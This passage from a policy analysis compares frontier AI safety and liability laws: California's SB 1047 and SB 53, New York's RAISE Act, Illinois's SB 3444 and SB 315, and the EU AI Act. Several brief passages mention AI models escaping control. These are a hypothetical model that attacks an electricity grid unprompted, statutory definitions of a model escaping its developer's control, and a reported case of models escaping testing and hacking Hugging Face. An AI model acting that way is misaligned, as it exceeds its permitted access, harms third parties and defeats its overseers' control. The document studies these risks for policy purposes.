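New York's A 8833, the strict liability bill in the 2025 count, would have imposed the kind of liability TechNet feared from AB 316. If it had covered XYZ's navigation software, the pedestrian could have recovered her losses even though XYZ had run every test. Neither A 8833 nor S 5668, the New York bill on chatbot owners' disclaimers, became law in 2025.

Legislators in Rhode Island and Illinois have also proposed strict or product liability for AI developers, but none of those bills has been enacted, and one 2026 Illinois bill instead offered developers a liability shield. A product liability statute, such as the national one the AI LEAD Act would create, could settle Froomkin's question about products and services. Unlike the question in AB 316, that one has no obvious answer, and companies could lose a good deal if legislators decide it against them.

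Tennessee considered a broad bill and two narrow ones in the same session. As introduced, SB 1493 contained both the felony for training emotionally supportive AI and the right to sue. It would also have let courts order a company to shut down its system until the company retrained it (PPC Land, *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*). On 23 April 2026 the state Senate replaced the whole text with a plan for an advisory council on AI (LegiList, *SB 1493*, 2026). On 22 May the governor signed that version, which contains neither the felony nor the right to sue. The council has until 31 January 2027 to submit a report (FastDemocracy, *SB 1493*, 2026). Earlier in April, the same legislature had passed the personhood bill with eight votes against it in the two chambers combined, and the governor had signed the one-page law on AI therapists.

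## California SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Frontier safety bills, like Tennessee's chatbot bill, have shrunk before becoming law. California's SB 1047, the earliest of them, would have made frontier developers take precautions against catastrophes and pay for harm if they failed to. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it.

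### What SB 1047 would have required

*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes SB 1047 as the first state or federal bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. Its final text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as costly modified versions of them. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision; or other harms of similar gravity.

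SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control, and publish a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for much beyond training and testing.

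The developer would also have had to send the attorney general a yearly compliance statement from a senior executive, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity and purpose of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules on audits and on the computing threshold.

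The same bill contained a liability rule that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and let the attorney general sue those that did not for compensation and punitive damages. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. Developers could not use contracts to pass this liability on to customers, and if a group of companies had arranged its structure to avoid paying, a court could make the affiliates pay as well. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue but preserved their existing tort claims.

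Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on computing power for a model, finds in testing that the model can break into industrial control systems, and releases it anyway. A customer's copy then attacks an electricity grid without being told to and destroys $2 billion of equipment. Under SB 1047, the release would have been illegal if the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, or $100 million, rising to 30% for a later violation. Even this penalty worked partly like liability, because it applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only failed to publish its safety protocol would have risked a court order but not a fine.

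### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the final version of SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Senate's vote was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's was six short of the 54 needed.

OpenAI, which had called for licensing a year earlier, argued that the bill might drive businesses out of California. Fortune (2024) reported that several Californian members of Congress also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Wiener replied that the bill was "light-touch" and matched safety commitments that OpenAI and other companies had made voluntarily. The groups that co-sponsored the bill included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, and the AI researcher Yoshua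 Bengio was a prominent supporter.

Opponents objected to both the bill's liability provisions and its safety requirements. Phillips-Robins and Singer list liability among the most controversial provisions, along with the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers. The shutdown requirement worried developers of open-source models, while the customer checks raised fears of surveillance and that competitors would have to share business information. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

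Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do, but he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not cite liability as a reason for the veto, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

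These reasons seem inconsistent with Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does even less about small but dangerous models. Like SB 1047, it does not distinguish between high-risk and ordinary settings. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold every year, whereas under SB 53 officials can only recommend changes to the legislature. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto gave him some of the evidence he had asked for. But SB 1047's duties and penalties probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggests, and the message does not show whether he objected more to the liability rule than to the shutdown requirement or the ban on risky releases.

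SB 1047's defeat is as much an example of a stalled liability bill as of a stalled ex-ante bill, though it is often cited as the latter.

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a California State Senate press release.

### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted AI experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

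The report mainly recommended transparency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis of SB 53, recounts how the report compared frontier developers with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. Frontier developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, so the experts wanted them to share their risk assessments with policymakers and outside researchers. The experts also recommended independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers who report dangers in good faith even if nobody has broken the law, and incident reporting that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. None of these recommendations concerns who should pay for harm.

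Wiener put many of them into SB 53 in July 2025. Until then, the bill had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate had approved that earlier version 37 to 0 in May, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for frontier regulation.

The strongest version of SB 53 also resembled SB 1047 in part. *CalCompute* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. It also proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, without requiring them to have that ability. At that point, the bill let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered.

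By September, Wiener had removed the audits and the attorney general's power to change the bill's scope. The maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large developer had risen from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would send the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally, in confidence, instead of publishing them. Contractors had lost their whistleblower protection. Developers now had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if it led to death or injury. The committee's staff said these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. A few of the changes also contradicted the expert report, which had favoured independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

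One amendment broadened the bill by lowering the threshold in its definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must:

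- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year
- publish a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months
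- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours where they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- give employees who work on safety an anonymous way to raise concerns

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

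The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. The framework must describe how the developer sets risk thresholds, tests models and protects their weights, but the law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are adequate. A developer could decide that a given risk is acceptable, publish that decision, and still comply with the law.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the section on fines names only large developers. But SB 53 penalises failures that would have carried no fine under SB 1047. A large developer that doesn't publish its framework can owe up to $1 million even if its models are harmless.

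The number of companies the law covers is uncertain. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, found three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The real number is almost certainly higher, since developers often keep their training computation secret. Anthropic also counted itself among the companies the bill would govern in its letter supporting SB 53.

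SB 53 drops almost all of SB 1047's liability rule. It lets employees sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger, but it gives neither the attorney general nor accident victims a new claim for compensation. The duty to take reasonable care became a statement in the preamble that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### How companies' positions changed

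Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In its letter, reproduced in the September analysis, the company said that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors were already doing, and that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They praised his earlier changes but wanted the bill to cover small developers of dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also considered a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright.

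No frontier developer appears by name on the September list of opponents, a marked change from OpenAI's open campaign against SB 1047. However, a company can leave the criticism to its trade association.

The Senate passed the final version of SB 53, the narrower bill, by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That was no more votes in favor than SB 1047 received, and almost the same margin. In the Assembly, support rose from 48 votes for SB 1047 to 59 for SB 53, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Both bills had enough votes to pass, so Wiener's cuts mainly gained him the governor's signature.

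### The RAISE Act before and after the governor's amendments

The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the New York State Legislature passed it, kept one of SB 1047's strongest provisions. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against that risk. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and could seek penalties of up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for any later one. SB 1047 set its maximum penalties as percentages of a model's computing cost, which would have come to the same two amounts for a model that cost $100 million, the minimum that bill covered.

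The bill contained no new right to compensation. It stated that it created no private right of action, and it left developers free to argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts also included third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Neither is in the text the legislature passed, so legislators dropped both before the bill reached Hochul.

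Hochul then negotiated for six months. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the resulting changes to pressure from the technology industry, though the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 with a memo that made her approval conditional on the changes, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also promised a new state office to receive incident reports. Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

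The New York State Legislature's amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original provisions with text that repeats much of SB 53 word for word. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the duty to have appropriate safeguards. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The section on violations no longer mentions court orders to stop a developer.

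Some of the changes made the law more demanding. Developers must now publish transparency reports and tell the state about risks from their internal use of models, neither of which the original required. The new office sits within the Department of Financial Services, and large developers must pay for it. They must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. This requirement resembles licensing, but the statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the law does not make filing conditional on a model's safety. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California.

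In the electricity grid example, the attorney general could have used the June version to seek up to $10 million and an order to withdraw the model. Under the amended law and SB 53, releasing the model is not in itself a violation. The developer would owe no fine if its framework allowed the release and its reports were honest and on time. If it had broken its framework, it would owe at most $1 million for a first violation, even though the accident destroyed $2 billion worth of equipment. The grid's owner could still sue for negligence under existing law in either state.

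CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on other states. Once a large state had enacted a version that industry could tolerate, bill sponsors and governors elsewhere had a compromise to copy. Illinois partly departed from this pattern in 2026 by requiring audits.

### Which provisions survived

The table follows SB 1047's main provisions through the later bills.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (law, 2026) |
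|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ex-ante rules** | | | | |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment | Yes | Yes, under the developer's own framework | Yes | Yes, under the developer's own framework |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
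| Third-party audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Both kinds** | | | | |
| Duty to take reasonable care or have appropriate safeguards | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Liability rules** | | | | |
| Damages for harm, through the attorney general | Yes | No | No | No |
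| Ban on shifting liability by contract | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liability of affiliated companies | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Maximum fine** | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Of SB 1047's eight ex-ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs, four remain in SB 53 and three in the amended RAISE Act. None of its three liability rules remains in either. The duty of reasonable care, which would have both governed developers' conduct in advance and given courts a standard for liability, is also absent from both. By this count, legislators cut a larger share of the liability rules than of the ex-ante rules, the opposite of what the common claim predicts.

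The count is only a rough guide because the provisions could be divided differently and the liability rules depended on one another. A ban on shifting liability by contract, for example, has little purpose once the liability itself is gone. The rules also differed in how much they would burden developers. All three liability rules could have cost a developer large sums, while the ex-ante rules ranged from publishing a document to withholding a finished product. The most burdensome ex-ante rules were dropped along with the liability rules, and most of those that remained require what Anthropic and several competitors were already doing.

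Hochul removed the RAISE Act's strictest duty on developers to act before harm occurs and cut its maximum fines by 90 percent. Her amendments can't show whether a governor would rather give up liability or such duties, because the bill she received had no damages provision to remove.

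## Illinois in 2026: a liability shield and an audit law

Illinois legislators considered a liability bill and a frontier safety bill in the same spring. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they published safety documents. SB 315 makes the largest developers publish similar documents, report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. SB 3444 never came to a vote. SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

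### What the shield would have covered

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety and security protocol (the bill's term for a safety framework) and follow it before releasing the model. It also had to publish a transparency report at release, with a summary of its risk assessments.

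Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no standard for their quality, and a "high-level summary" was enough. A developer needed no new documents for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. Compliance with another state's similar law also counted, so a company that already obeyed California's SB 53 might have qualified for the shield without doing more. A developer that published nothing would have lost the protection but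 faced no fine.

### What a victim could still have claimed

In the earlier example of the electricity grid, a developer releases a model that attacks the grid without being told to and destroys $2 billion of equipment. This would have been a critical harm under SB 3444. The grid's owner would have had to prove that the developer was reckless, rather than just careless. Recklessness broadly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead without good reason.

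The developer in the example had found in testing that its model could break into industrial control systems, so the owner would have had a reasonable case. If the developer had never run that test, the owner could probably have shown only carelessness, and the claim would have failed. A developer that didn't look for a danger would therefore have been safer from lawsuits than one that found it. The protocol had to cover testing for foreseeable critical harms, but the developer chose the tests.

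*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who thought the bill set the bar "very low". Lior explained that the law typically disregards the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI.

Victims of smaller disasters would have kept their ordinary claims. If the attack on the grid had destroyed $900 million of equipment, the owner could have sued the careless developer for negligence and sought the full amount, even though the same developer could have owed nothing for the $2 billion attack. The shield also would have covered a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention, so it would not have applied if a human hacker directed the attack with the model's help.

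A victim could also have defeated the shield by showing that the developer had skipped a required document or broken its protocol before release. A later breach, such as ending the monitoring the protocol described, might not have mattered, because the bill required the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". The bill protected only developers, so victims could still have sued a company that deployed the model or a person who used it to build a weapon, though few such defendants could pay for a disaster of this size.

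### OpenAI's support and its reversal

Democratic Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. He called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* In April an OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told Munis that transparency laws should not give developers a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Legal scholars were harsher. Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI considered the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

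In mid-May, Caitlin Niedermeyer, representing OpenAI, told the state Senate in written testimony that the company did "not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444. She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path towards national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

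This explanation is hard to accept because the bill contained little besides the shield. Developers had to publish safety documents only if they wanted the protection, so without the shield, SB 3444 would have imposed no safety duties for OpenAI to support.

SB 3444 never received a committee vote. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that the Senate also sent back a frontier safety bill with the same title as SB 315 that day. Being sent back doesn't amount to a rejection, since SB 315 went back to Assignments in April 2025 and legislators revived it a year later. BillTrack50 (2026) lists SB 3444 as in committee rather than dead.

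### What SB 315 requires

The audit law began as SB 3261, which Anthropic supported in April. Munis reports that SB 3261 covered children's safety as well as catastrophic risk, and would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. In May, Senator Mary Edly-Allen put the frontier safety provisions into SB 315, an idle bill from the previous year, and left out those on children.

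The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, and imposes most of the same duties. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework from 2028, publish transparency reports, and send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. The deadlines for incident reports match New York's. As in New York, large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contact details and pay a share of the state's costs, but Illinois requires a new statement every year instead of every two years.

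Developers may not punish safety employees for telling officials or managers about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report problems, update them every month on the investigation, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the stronger internal reporting duties among the law's distinctive features, along with the audits and a ban on local AI regulation.

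From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements about risk. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

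The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on site. In its report, the auditor must describe and explain any material departure from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency.

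These rules make the auditor only partly independent. The developer chooses the auditor, pays it, and may keep the same one indefinitely. The law does not specify whether selling consulting services to the developer gives an auditor a financial interest in the developer. Illinois also does not license these auditors.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's main fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The emergency management agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing its yearly statement or not correcting false information in it. Failing to follow its framework puts a developer in violation, but receiving a critical audit does not. The law does not let private parties sue under it, but it preserves every existing remedy. The grid's owner could still sue for negligence, and could use a published audit report as evidence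 that the developer had ignored its own framework.

### Votes, supporters and opponents

Five senators cast the only votes against SB 315 in the committee and final votes recorded in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Senate Executive Committee, first amendment | 13–0 |
| 20 May | Senate Executive Committee, second amendment | 13–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 52–5 |
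| 26 May | House Executive Committee | 12–0 |
| 27 May | House floor | 110–0 |

The Republican leaders of both chambers and Cunningham, who had introduced the shield, became co-sponsors. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

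OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, as did the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that had also backed SB 53 and RAISE. Most of the opposition came from trade groups and concerned the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, said no American company was accredited to audit frontier models, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). He also worried about the effect on open-source models.

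The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that none exist for frontier safety. The testimony also objects to a ban on releases that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of risks to children, but neither was in the text the Senate had passed five days earlier.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) asked Pritzker to veto SB 315 and first study whether credible auditors existed, as Virginia had decided to do. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) wanted Illinois to wait for results from California and New York, and complained that the bill had no clear safe harbour. Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, according to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

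Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. The trade groups were right that the law does not define the standards. But much of the required work is checking whether a company published certain documents and kept the commitments in them, which does not require a new science of AI safety. It is less clear whether such audits would detect a dangerous model.

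### Why the audit law passed and the shield did not

Bad publicity probably hurt SB 3444. A bill that protects companies from liability after 100 deaths is easy to attack, and headlines such as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described it much as an opponent would. But by April the bill had spent two months in the Senate without a committee vote, so it may never have had much support. Still, the Senate kept extending the deadline for committee action, and the bill was pending when OpenAI disowned the shield. The last deadline passed about a week later.

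The split between developers also weakened the shield, since Anthropic's opposition kept Cunningham from presenting it as something the whole industry needed. The two companies agreed on SB 315, which probably best explains why the audits survived. New York legislators had dropped a similar requirement from RAISE under industry pressure. Illinois legislators faced the same pressure from trade groups, but Didech could answer that companies subject to the audits were willing to accept them.

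But OpenAI may have endorsed the bill partly because it was advancing. The endorsement came in the same week as the first unanimous committee vote, and Transformer leaves open whether the company had come to take the risks more seriously or was "simply reading the room".

OpenAI had a wider reason to support state laws. *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reports that the company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, described a strategy of "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage large states to copy one another's laws until they amounted to a national standard. That explains why OpenAI would want Illinois to follow California and New York, but not why it accepted audits, which neither state required.

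The existing laws also gave legislators a template, which let them move quickly. Only 16 days passed between Edly-Allen's first amendment and the final House vote. SB 53 already required large developers to do much of what SB 315 requires. But the template didn't include audits, so it can't explain why Illinois added them, the bill's one major new provision.

The delayed start made the audits easier to accept. Senate Republican leader John Curran had objected in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Edly-Allen then amended the bill to specify who could do the audits and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the emergency management agency had all asked for changes, according to Schweikert (2026), *Illinois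 lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Curran became a co-sponsor. NetChoice and CCIA remained opposed after the delay, so the delay seems to have won over legislators more than trade groups.

SB 315 also cost developers little. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls it "not a particularly burdensome bill" because it covers only the largest developers and two of them endorsed it. SB 3444 could have saved a developer billions of dollars after a single disaster. SB 315 was the stronger safety measure, but it changed much less about who would pay for a catastrophe.

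SB 3444 would have let developers pay less, so its failure does not show that legislators are reluctant to make them pay. The changes to SB 315 are better evidence of reluctance. Legislators added the clause that rules out private suits and left out SB 3261's provisions on harm to children, though those provisions may not have let families sue. The Illinois General Assembly's summary of *HB4705*, a similar House bill, lists civil penalties, so Munis may have been describing fines. Either way, neither SB 315 nor SB 3444 changed what an injured person in Illinois can recover from a frontier developer.

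OpenAI has since taken differing positions on stricter state laws. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). But The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI and Google split from Anthropic over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Those evaluators would assess the models' catastrophic risks, whereas auditors in Illinois check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework.

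## The European Union: the AI Act passed and the liability directive was withdrawn

The European Union enacted binding safety rules for frontier developers in 2024 and abandoned a fairly modest AI liability proposal in 2025, the opposite of what the common claim predicts. But between those two decisions, it enacted a stricter liability law that covers AI along with other products.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must then agree on the same text. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each country must achieve through its own laws.

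| Measure | Kind of rule | Proposed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (regulation) | Ex-ante | April 2021 | In force since August 2024, with some duties delayed |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective products | September 2022 | Adopted in 2024; covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | Easier proof in claims based on fault | September 2022 | Withdrawn in 2025 |
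| Digital Omnibus on AI (regulation) | Amends the AI Act | November 2025 | In force since July 2026 |

### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The Commission drafted the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, mainly to regulate AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. In 2023 legislators rushed to add rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. CSIS reports that national governments were reluctant to put duties on these models' developers. Even the strictest negotiators never considered requiring a shutdown capability or putting duties on cloud companies, both of which SB 1047 did. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it unanimously in May.

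The strictest of the new rules cover models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. This is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. By the estimates CSIS uses, about 18 models exceeded the EU threshold in May 2026, compared with three for California's. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models.

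For these models, developers' main duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

The Act states these duties in broad terms and leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies in another way. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. A single death is enough to require a report, a far lower threshold than in the American definitions of catastrophic risk. Even the hospital patient's allergic reaction might be reportable if it seriously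 harmed her health.

The code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified experts. AI companies objected that this went beyond the Act, which treats outside evaluation as optional. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Breaking the rules can be expensive. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €500 million in turnover could therefore owe €15 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

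### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended RAISE Act gives officials a comparable power. If a developer offers commitments, the Commission can make those legally binding instead of ordering measures.

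The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents.

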